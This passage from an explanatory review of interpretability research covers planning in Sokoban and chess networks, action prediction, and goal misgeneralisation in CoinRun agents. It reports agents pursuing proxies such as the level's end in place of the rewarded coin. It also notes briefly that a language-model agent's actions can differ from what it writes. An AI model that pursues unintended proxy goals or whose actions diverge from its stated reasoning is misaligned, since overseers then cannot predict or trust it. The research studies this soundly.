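Bush and colleagues also saved the agent after every million steps of early training, up to 50 million. The versions whose routes were easier to decode gained more from extra time on medium-difficulty levels. This correlation is weaker evidence, because many abilities improve together early in training. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied another DRC and found that the benefit of extra time appeared within 70 million steps. The benefit then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, probably because the agent had learned to solve more of the medium levels without extra time.

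### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues wrote new ones into the network. They took the probe's weights for an answer *k*, written **w**<sub>k</sub>, and added them to the activations **g** at a chosen square:

$$\mathbf g'_{x,y}=\mathbf g_{x,y}+\mathbf w_k$$

This pushes the probe towards answer *k* at that square. If the rest of the network reads the square the way the probe does, the network's plan should change too.

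The researchers designed 25 levels of each of two types, then rotated and reflected them to make 200 of each. In the first type, the agent can reach the boxes by a short route or a long one. The researchers added the vector for "never" at squares on the short route, and the vector for the direction of travel at the first square of the long route. In the second type, three boxes stand next to targets and the fourth can reach its target by a short or a long route. Here they added "never" along the short route, and the direction of the long route at the box's starting square. In both types, they added "never" at every step, but added the direction only until the agent or box had passed. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

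| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked a direction only at the start of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. In the examples they show, the decoded arrows switch to the long route as well. A by-product of rules would not have this effect, so the experiment supports the third condition well.

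Random vectors also succeeded about 30% of the time in most conditions. Their success rates for the agent's path varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets of vectors. Almost any large enough change may disrupt the short path and leave the long one as the only option. Part of the probe vectors' success may therefore come from this disruption, regardless of what "never" represents in the network. The probe and random vectors differed most clearly for box routes in the third layer, where the probe vectors succeeded 80.6% of the time and the random ones 4.1%.

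### How the network builds a route

These experiments show that researchers can read and change the routes, but they don't show how the network produces them. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of that process in the DRC from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a network trained for 2 billion steps. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and found that many directly represent a direction of movement, so researchers can read them without a probe.

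| Type of channel | Number | What it represents at each square |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box from here in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will move from here in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
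| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The 59 channels in the first three rows are the *path channels*. Some represent moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others represent moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network can therefore plan for two boxes that will pass through the same square in different directions. A long-term channel represents the second push until the agent has made the first, and then a short-term channel represents it.

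The small level below shows, in simplified form, how the channels build a route. A is the agent, B is the box, T is the target and # is a wall. An arrow marks a square from which the agent would push the box in that direction, and + marks a square where both "down" and "right" are active.

```
 The level         Partway           Finished route

 # # # # # #       # # # # # #       # # # # # #
 # A . . . #       # A . . . #       # A . . . #
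 # . B . . #       # . + → → #       # . ↓ . . #
 # . . # # #       # . ↓ # # #       # . ↓ # # #
 # . . . T #       # . . → T #       # . → → T #
 # # # # # #       # # # # # #       # # # # # #
```

Let *R*(*y*, *x*) and *D*(*y*, *x*) be the activations of a "box right" and a "box down" channel at row *y* and column *x*, with rows numbered from the top. If we leave out the other directions, the duplicate channels and the gates that control each update, the new value of *R* is roughly

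$$\begin{aligned}R'(y,x)\approx{}&\kappa R(y,x)+\alpha R(y,x-1)+\beta R(y,x+1)\\&+\tau D(y-1,x)-\omega D(y,x)-\lambda\,\text{wall}(y,x)\end{aligned}$$

where the Greek letters are positive constants and "wall" is 1 for a wall and 0 otherwise. The first term keeps an existing arrow active, and the others correspond to the steps of the process:

- **Starting.** Before this update applies, the part of the network that reads the board activates channels near the box and the target. In the example, these include "down" and "right" at the box, and "right" on the square to the left of the target.
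- **Extending forwards (α).** Pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, where the agent can push it right again. The kernel therefore extends "right" from the box along its row.
- **Extending backwards (β).** The same kind of kernel works in reverse. If the last push before the target is to the right, the push before that may be too, so "right" also spreads leftwards from the target.
- **Turning (τ).** A box pushed down from the row above arrives on this square, where the agent can push it right. This joins the "down" arrows from the box to the "right" arrows from the target. A similar term, left out here, turns routes backwards. Turning kernels have smaller weights than straight ones, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.
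- **Pruning (λ).** The "right" arrows from the box run into the outer wall, where the activation becomes negative. The backward kernel then carries the negative value back along the row and weakens those arrows.
- **Competing (ω).** "Down" and "right" suppress each other at the box's square. As "right" weakens, "down" wins.

The network then converts the box's route into moves for the agent. To push the box down, the agent has to stand above it, so another kernel copies "box down" into an "agent down" channel one square higher. The agent channels also extend a path from the agent to the box. Finally, the next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square and pass it to the output layer.

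Each kernel in the network is a simple rule that applies to a square and its neighbours, but applying these rules repeatedly produces and tests a whole route. The kernels also encode where a box will be after each push, which is part of a model of the game, even though nobody trained the network to predict the next state.

### Testing the mechanism

If the network drops a route because it is blocked, hiding the obstacle from the network should keep the route in place. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 level where a route growing back from the target runs into a wall, fades and is replaced by another. They replaced the negative activations near the wall with positive ones of the same size. The blocked route stayed, and the resulting plan went through the wall.

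They then repeated the change on cases from 512 levels where an arrow next to a square with a negative value had lost more than half its activation in a single step. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower figure to other uses the short-term channels have for negative values, such as competition between directions. This experiment is much better evidence for the second condition than pictures of changing routes, because it tests why a route disappears.

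They also tested the competition in a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route suppresses the other within two steps, but when they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

However, the network evaluates routes crudely. In another level, the researchers gave it two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because it reached the target with higher activation. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. Every step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, but the path channels don't seem to count steps. The network usually chooses short routes because they are complete sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network has a learned objective that differs from its training reward.

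Another experiment tested which channels carry the plan from one step to the next. The researchers erased what some channels had stored and let the network refill them from the latest observation and the other channels. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The agent could still solve some levels without the stored plan, presumably because the network can rebuild short routes before each move.

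The other 37 channels still matter, despite the smaller drop. They include the next-action channels, which store little because the network recomputes them for every move. When the researchers changed those channels to make the agent take a different action, they succeeded about 99% of the time.

In the same test, directly changing the box-movement channels redirected the agent's next action in 86.3% of cases, and adding vectors from a box-movement probe did so in 82.5%. For agent movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Scores for agent movement were lower partly because those channels have no effect when the agent is pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes find a representation that is predictive but not causal, because the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the route. The results support this far more for the agent probe than for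 the box probe, which did nearly as well as the channels. These percentages aren't comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, whose interventions had to steer the agent through a whole level.

The two studies also examined different parts of the recurrent state. Each layer of a DRC carries forward two sets of activations, the cell state and the hidden state. Bush and colleagues probed and changed the cell state, while the path channels are in the hidden state. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, replacing the stored cell state with its average reduced performance by about 21%, but doing the same to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any levels. The two states look similar, so finding a route in one doesn't show which state the network mainly relies on.

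### Larger boards, other networks and unexplained channels

The mechanism also explains a failure on large boards. The network trained on 10 × 10 boards, counting the outer walls. It could solve one winding level at 20 × 20, but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. The arrows in the path channels get weaker as a route grows, and after 10 to 15 squares the network can't extend the route.

If so, stronger kernels should help. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by a constant, the agent solved the 40 × 40 level. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but according to its appendix, 1.2 worked and 1.4 left the network stuck in a loop. With 1.2, the agent also solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, whereas the original network had failed on any larger than 15 × 15. On levels larger than 25 × 25, the arrows faded again.

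The network's output layer works only on boards of the original size, so for larger boards the researchers replaced it with a probe that reads the next action from the last layer. The probe predicted the original network's actions with 77.9% accuracy, so the agent on the large boards differed somewhat from the original. The test still supports the explanation, which correctly identified which weights to change and in which direction.

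The researchers examined four more DRCs trained from different random starting weights. They labelled these networks' channels automatically, according to how well each channel predicted later movements. On the original network, this method recovered the hand-labelled box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%. All four networks had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend routes in both directions, and most showed clear competition between directions. The mechanism is therefore not specific to one training run, although the researchers analysed these networks in much less detail.

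In the original network, 21 of the 96 channels have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as not very useful, but the erasure experiment can't confirm this because it tested them together with 16 others. The labels of the remaining channels are approximate. Predictions based on what is on the board and where the agent and boxes will move had an average correlation of 0.66 with the activations of the box-movement channels and 0.48 with those of the combined-path channels.

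The agent sometimes pushes one box partway, moves another and then returns to the first. This can save steps, but the mechanism doesn't explain when the agent switches boxes. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also make it choose a different route for no apparent reason.

### A rediscovery test with AI research agents

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) used the study by Bush and colleagues to test whether AI systems can do open-ended research. Du and Chung gave language-model agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. The language-model agents worked in Station, a system where they choose their own questions, run experiments and write papers for one another. They had no access to Bush and colleagues' paper or the internet.

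Before the runs began, Du and Chung divided the paper's main results into 11 findings. They counted a finding as recovered only if the agents stated it in their final report and gave experimental evidence. Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.33 findings. It recovered almost all of the four findings about probing, but only 64% of the four about how plans develop and 60% of the three about interventions. The agents did not find the *bidirectional search*, in which routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Other AI research systems recovered between 6% and 19% of the 11 findings.

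This modestly supports the original results, since it suggests that other investigators starting from the same question can reach many of the same conclusions. But the question hints at internal plans, and the agents studied the original paper's setup, so the test provides little evidence about other networks. Some of the language models may also have been trained on the paper, which came out in April 2025. Du and Chung can't rule this out, although they note that recalling a finding was not enough to score.

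The test is not fully independent either, since Stephen Chung co-wrote both papers. A language model scored the reports. As a check, one of the original study's authors scored six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the model on 64 of 66 judgments.

The agents' failure to find bidirectional search is only weak evidence against it. Bush and colleagues inferred bidirectional search from pictures of developing routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues later found kernels for both directions in the weights of five networks.

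### Beyond this network and game

Sokoban suits a DRC unusually well because every square of the board has its own place in the network, a push moves a box by one square, and a kernel passes information to neighbouring squares. The game also has no chance or hidden information. In other settings, a network may not be able to represent a route so simply. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that even for Sokoban, a transformer or another kind of recurrent network might learn a different algorithm.

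Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a DRC with one layer and nine ticks per move, in another with nine layers and one tick, and in a ResNet, a convolutional network without a recurrent state. They report preliminary probing evidence from a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. All of these networks use convolutions, and both games take place on a grid. Bush and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

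Their three conditions can apply to any agent, but the experiments depend on guessing what its plans consist of. In Sokoban, the obvious guess, a direction for each square, was right. For an agent that controls a robot arm or browses the web, a plan might consist of intermediate goals or expected changes in the environment. If a probe for future moves finds nothing in such an agent, the agent may still be planning in terms the researcher didn't think to look for.

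## When the computed plan and the chosen action part

Changing the Sokoban network's plan usually changed the agent's route, so the plan helps explain the agent's moves. But an agent may not follow a plan found inside it. In some positions, a chess-playing network seems to find the winning move and then play something else, although it is hard to tell how often it had worked the move out.

### A chess engine without its search

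Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. The network has two outputs. Its *policy head* gives a probability for each legal move, and its *value head* estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search explores possible continuations from the current position. At each position in the tree, it follows the move *a* with the highest

$$q_a+c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

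Here *q<sub>a</sub>* is the average value so far after that move, and *p<sub>a</sub>* is the policy head's probability for it. The search has tried the move *n<sub>a</sub>* times from this position, out of *n* tries for all moves, and *c* sets how much it explores. The search therefore starts with moves that have a high policy probability and keeps returning to those with a high average value. The engine then plays the move it has tried most often.

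*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela trains its network by playing games against itself using search. The policy head learns to match the share of search visits each move received, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game. If a knight move gets 70 of 100 visits, the policy head's target for that move is 0.7. The network learns to guess in a single pass what the search would conclude after evaluating hundreds of positions.

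Leela looks ahead when its search is running, because programmers wrote the search to do that. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched the search off to find out whether the network had learned to look ahead by itself. The version they studied had learned from searches run by an earlier Leela network. It is a strong player even without search. A bot using only the policy head of a slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

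The network is a transformer with 15 layers, and each of the 64 squares has its own activations in every layer. The policy head scores a move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve.

### Evidence that the network looks ahead

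In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network looks ahead, what it stores on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues looked for positions like this in 900,000 Lichess puzzles that each have one winning move. They kept those that Leela solved and a much smaller network didn't, and required the opponent's reply to be fairly easy to predict. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. The results therefore come from positions chosen because look-ahead was likely, and Leela may play many ordinary positions without it.

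The researchers first used activation patching. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, for example by removing one pawn, so that Leela no longer favoured the winning move. They chose alterations that hardly affected the smaller network, to keep the difference subtle. Then they ran Leela on the original board, replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered board, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), fell.

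Replacing the activations in layer 10 for the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the altered square or the first move's landing square also had large effects, as expected. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

An *attention head* is a part of a layer that moves information between squares of the board, with a separate weight for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the weight for that pair to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero.

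Other heads connect squares that a particular kind of piece could move between. In the example, the researchers would block what the rook heads carry from h4, which should remove the information that a rook there gives checkmate. They did this for puzzles that continue beyond the third move, using the heads for whichever piece makes that move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. This is the study's best evidence that the network uses the consequences of a future move to choose the present one.

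A simple probe given the landing square of the first move predicted that of the third with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights reached 15%. Such high accuracy is possible partly because the selected puzzles have one clear continuation.

The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17%, where cutting the single weight in layer 12 had less effect than cutting the head's other weights.

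### Longer lines and alternatives

Jenner and colleagues traced only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines and to positions with two good moves. Probes found some information about the landing square of the seventh move, the player's fourth. Their accuracy at that distance was low, but better than on a random network.

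To study alternative lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network's choice of first move depends partly on what each move leads to.

The mechanism depended heavily on the position. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that the layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move lands elsewhere, especially if the third move is checkmate. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single attention head had little effect. "Leela looks two moves ahead" is therefore too general to explain a particular move, because the head responsible in one position may have little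 effect in another.

Surprisingly, neither study found that the square of the opponent's reply had much direct effect when it differed from the squares of the player's own moves, even though a player who works through a line also has to consider the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that removing information about the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. Another possibility is that the network recognises a familiar combination, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a file for a rook, without working through it move by move, though it would still need information from the square where the rook gives checkmate. Cruz says the experiments can't show whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

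### Reading a move from every layer

These studies examined puzzles that the network solves. Sandmann and colleagues looked for puzzles that it solves partway through and then gets wrong.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running set of activations. To read a policy from layer 8, for example, Sandmann and colleagues run the network normally up to layer 8 and set the outputs of all later layers to zero. They keep the steps that rescale the activations, then apply the network's own policy head to get a probability for every legal move. They don't train a new decoder for each layer because such decoders learn to reproduce the final output, which would hide the disagreements they want to find.

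The table shows how well some of these policies play and how much probability they give to the winning move in two puzzles that the full network gets wrong. Layers are numbered from 0, and the ratings come from a tournament between the layers.

| Policy read after | Elo rating | Rook sacrifice that wins material | Queen sacrifice that forces checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 609 | 0.7% | 62.9% |
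| Layer 4 | 908 | 71.7% | 18.9% |
| Layer 8 | 1,030 | 73.3% | 27.7% |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 | 88.0% | 33.2% |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 | 86.9% | 41.8% |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 | 12.1% | 36.0% |

In the first puzzle, the full network favors two safe rook moves that lead to roughly equal positions. In the second, a pawn move that gives up a forced win overtakes the queen sacrifice by about a tenth of a percentage point.

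Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*, because the correct first move ranks highest at an earlier layer but not in the final output. They used filters similar to Jenner and colleagues' and also required the full network to find the player's remaining moves once the earlier ones had been played. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network's top choice is a quiet move, which is not a forcing tactical move such as a capture or check.

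The look-ahead mechanism still works in these puzzles. Patching the landing squares of later moves has the same pattern of effects as in solved puzzles, though somewhat smaller. Cutting the single weight in layer 12 again reduces the log odds of the solution by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. Probes predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

### Steering against safe play

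Sandmann and colleagues propose that the later layers override the solution because training biased them toward safe play. Most sacrifices are mistakes, so this bias would help in ordinary games but hurt in these puzzles.

To measure what each layer prefers, they used formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, that score features such as the safety of a player's king or the threats against them. If *c* is one of these scores, layer ℓ's preference for it is

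$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big]$$

where π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*, *s* is the current position, and *s<sub>m</sub>* is the position after the move. Suppose a layer gives a probability of 0.7 to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 0.3 to a move that lowers it by 20. Its preference for king safety is 7 − 6 = 1. On 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

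They then calculated which direction in the activations would raise or lower each preference in the full network, averaging over the same kind of game positions. Adding this direction to every square's activations steers the network towards the feature, and subtracting it does the opposite. The best setting made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the final layer.

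On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this setting solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, raising its success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting. Random directions had a much smaller effect.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether training might have rewarded the safe moves in these positions. They ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle to see what the policy head's target would have been. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the solution. The network therefore falls short of its training objective here, probably because such positions were rare or absent in training.

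### Whether the middle layers had solved the puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network computes the solution and that learned priors then override it. But the correct move can also rank highest at a middle layer without the network having computed the solution. Similarly, a weak player who likes captures and checks will find many winning sacrifices without working out why they win, and will also make many that lose.

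The middle layers play much like that. Layer 10 has a rating of only 1,082, and its ranking of the moves correlates only weakly with the final ranking. Even layer 13 is about 600 points weaker than the full network, which would score about 97% against it by the usual Elo formula. The queen sacrifice in the table was already the top choice after layer 0, long before the layers where researchers have found look-ahead. The network can't have looked ahead by then in the way these studies describe, so its early choice of the correct move was probably a lucky guess.

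The selection adds to the problem because it includes only puzzles where the final layer is wrong and at least one earlier layer is right, so a puzzle can count as forgotten even if the earlier layer was right by chance. At layer 13, where we would expect a finished solution to appear, the correct move ranks highest in only 43.7% of these puzzles.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the solution than after the network's top move. Each of these estimates requires making the move and running the network again on the new position. On the puzzle position itself, the value head's average chance of a win is 21.6%, compared with 75.6% after the solution. The network can often detect the win once the sacrifice has been played, but these estimates don't show that it had found the win beforehand.

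This isn't decisive either, because the value head learns to predict the results of the network's own play. If the policy head is unlikely to play the winning move, a low estimate may be accurate. Averaging the estimates after each legal move, weighted by the policy head's probability of playing that move, gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct estimate.

The steering experiment has a similar weakness. The same setting that recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to restore. Steering towards aggressive play helps with puzzles in general, since the winning move is usually a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the features they steered were just markers for such moves. They found a moderate link, and reducing the concern with threats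 worked better than that link would predict.

The best evidence for their interpretation comes from cutting connections and then checking the move ranking at layer 13, where the correct move ranks highest in 3,781 forgotten puzzles. The researchers cut the connection in layer 12 that carries information back from the third move, and a similar one in layer 13 that partly does the same job. The correct move lost first place in 32.2% of these puzzles, compared with 8.4% when they cut another strongly weighted connection in each of the two heads. So in many of these puzzles, the preference at layer 13 depended on look-ahead, and the final layer still reversed it.

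That 32.2% is about 1,200 puzzles, or 14% of all the forgotten ones. Some of these would have changed under any disturbance, given the 8.4%. But look-ahead information may also reach the first move's square by other routes, so Sandmann and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. The override probably occurs in many positions, but the evidence doesn't establish that the network computed and then dropped the solution in all 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

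A further test could show whether a middle layer distinguishes sacrifices that work from similar ones that fail. The altered boards from the patching experiments would be a good start, because a small change to the position makes the same move much worse. If layer 10 favours the rook sacrifice equally on the original and altered boards, it favours sacrifices whether or not they work. If it favours the sacrifice only on the original board, its output probably reflects some analysis of the position.

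### Predicting actions from inside the agent

If a plan usually determines what an agent does, knowing the plan should help us predict the agent's next actions. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested this with four agents that play Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker both plan with a learned model of the game. MuZero uses a fixed search procedure, while Thinker learns how to use its model. The third agent is a DRC, the type of network in which researchers later found plans. The fourth, IMPALA, is a standard model-free agent that the paper classes as non-planning.

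For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five actions were right. One version received only the current board and action. Another also received information from inside the agent: the most explored line of play for MuZero, every simulated line for Thinker, and activations for the DRC and IMPALA.

With 50,000 training examples, access to the plan raised accuracy for MuZero from 40% to 87%, and Thinker's gain was similar. MuZero searches again before every move and may then depart from its earlier plan, which could explain some of the remaining errors.

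Activations from the DRC and IMPALA improved prediction accuracy only moderately. Since IMPALA's activations helped too, better prediction isn't enough to show that an agent has a plan. Chung and colleagues point out that activations may contain a plan, or may just represent the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

The researchers also predicted actions without looking inside the agent's network. For the DRC and IMPALA, they trained a model of the game, ran the agent inside it for five steps and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than using the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the model was almost perfect. When the researchers made the game harder to model accurately, for example by replacing a quarter of the agent's moves with no move, predictions from simulation generally lost more accuracy than predictions from plans. An agent running inside a poor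 model may meet situations unlike any in its training and behave differently, whereas a plan made with a poor model can still help predict the agent's actions.

The ranking was less clear for events. The researchers coloured one empty square blue and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The activations of the DRC and IMPALA didn't improve these predictions, probably because the colour had no effect on reward, so representing it had no benefit in training.

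Simulation predicts IMPALA's actions very well without showing how IMPALA chooses them. Accurate predictions may be enough for someone who only needs a warning that a vehicle is about to turn left.

### When a plan explains an action

In one forgotten puzzle, the network can force checkmate on the third move but gives the correct first move a probability of only 5.8%. When Sandmann and colleagues cut the single look-ahead weight in layer 12, that probability fell to 1.0%. Look-ahead made the winning move almost six times as likely, so it can't explain why the network preferred another move.

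A plan can therefore explain an action only if it favours that action over the one we are comparing it with. The plan's influence is worth checking even when the agent plays well. Suppose a chess network's look-ahead and its preference for safe play both favour the same rook move. Reading the plan would correctly predict the move, but if the preference is strong enough, the network would have made the same move without the plan. To find out, a researcher has to remove the plan and leave the preference in place, then do the reverse. If the network still plays the rook move in both cases, either one would have been enough, and the plan is only part of the explanation.

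The network also has to compute the plan early enough for it to affect the choice. If an action ranks first before the network computes where that action leads, the plan may strengthen the preference but didn't create it. Reading both the plan and the action ranking at every layer can show which came first, provided that the readings from early layers are valid.

The test also has to apply to the specific decision being explained. The layer-12 weight had a large effect in just over a tenth of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, so its average importance is weak evidence about any one move. A more convincing test is to change the plan in that position and see whether the agent switches to the next action in the new plan, as the Sokoban agent did when researchers wrote a longer route into its network.

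Later parts of the network can override even a plan that passes these tests. If the final layer reverses the plan in some positions, a good explanation has to include what caused the reversal. A preference for safety is a plausible cause in Leela, but Sandmann and colleagues have not identified the parts of the final layer that implement it. A language-model agent's actions can similarly differ from what it writes.

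## What the agent is trying to reach

A plan shows where a move leads, but not why the agent is heading there. The agent may be aiming at what its training rewarded, or at something that merely accompanied the reward, such as a doormat that lay in front of every exit. The Sokoban network plans routes from boxes to targets, and its training rewarded it for putting boxes on targets, so the first explanation seems obvious, but the plans alone don't rule out the second.

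The video game CoinRun shows how ambiguous the word "goal" is. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to collect a coin. If the coin is always at the right end, someone who asks about a trained agent's goal could mean any of four things.

| Meaning of "goal" | In CoinRun | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The reward used in training | 10 for touching the coin | Read the training code |
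| The result the agent reliably brings about | Arriving at the right-hand end | Run the agent in altered levels |
| A goal represented in the network | Perhaps the coin, perhaps the end wall, perhaps nothing | Change the activations and see whether the agent heads somewhere else |
| A habit that happened to pay | Moving right and jumping over whatever is in the way | Put the agent where the habit fails |

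### A coin that never moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind. A program generated each layout at random but always placed the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Getting the coin and going to the end therefore required the same actions in every training level, so watching the agent in those levels could not show which goal it had learned.

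The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which happens when an agent in new conditions keeps its skills but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something else. An agent that got stuck or ran into enemies would also earn little reward, but it would have lost its skills.

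Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level later found coins anywhere in it. *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, reports success with an agent that kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved, without any information about rewards there.

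"Go to the end" is ambiguous, because the agent could be heading for the end wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The agents have two outputs, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates the return and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and in 950 test images it was about the same with or without a visible coin. Someone who used these estimates to explain the agent's behaviour would wrongly predict that it would stop at the wall. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

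The researchers also proposed a way to tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal or following a fixed routine. They compare how probable its path would be if it were trying to reach a goal, averaged over possible goals, with how probable the path would be under fixed rules, averaged over possible rules. In a small grid world, a policy that always went to the goal's old position had a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

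The calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger, and the result depends on which goals and rules the researcher includes. The researchers did not run it on CoinRun. A simpler test in CoinRun would be a level where the only way to the right-hand end starts with a long detour to the left. An agent with a habit of moving right would get stuck, while one trying to reach the end might take the detour.

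### Finding objects in the CoinRun network

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had already examined a CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They first combined a hidden layer's channels into a few features, several of which detected particular objects, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They then used *attribution*, which estimates how much each part of a layer contributes to an output, to find which objects raised or lowered the critic's estimate.

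At one point, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. This suggests that the critic had learned to assign value to coins. But the shape was next to a wall, as the coin usually is at the end of a level, so it may also have looked like the end. In a different network, Langosco and colleagues found that attribution highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

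Hilton and colleagues tested their feature labels by editing the network's weights to make the agent blind to one kind of hazard. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused it to fail.

| Version | Failed at buzzsaws | Failed at left-moving enemies | Failed at right-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
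| Edited to ignore left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits mostly affected the intended hazard. The agent also failed more often at right-moving enemies after the second edit, perhaps because enemies can change direction. But the agent with the buzzsaw edit still did much better than the original agent when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. These edits are good evidence about how the agent avoids hazards, but they don't show what it is trying to reach because they don't involve the coin or the end wall.

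Hilton and colleagues suspected that features become interpretable only when training is varied enough. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, compared with 84% in networks trained on 100,000. The judgments were subjective, and the team considers the hypothesis "highly unproven". CoinRun's levels varied in layout but not in where the coin was, so a network could have clear features for objects and still not distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

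### Redirecting an agent in a maze

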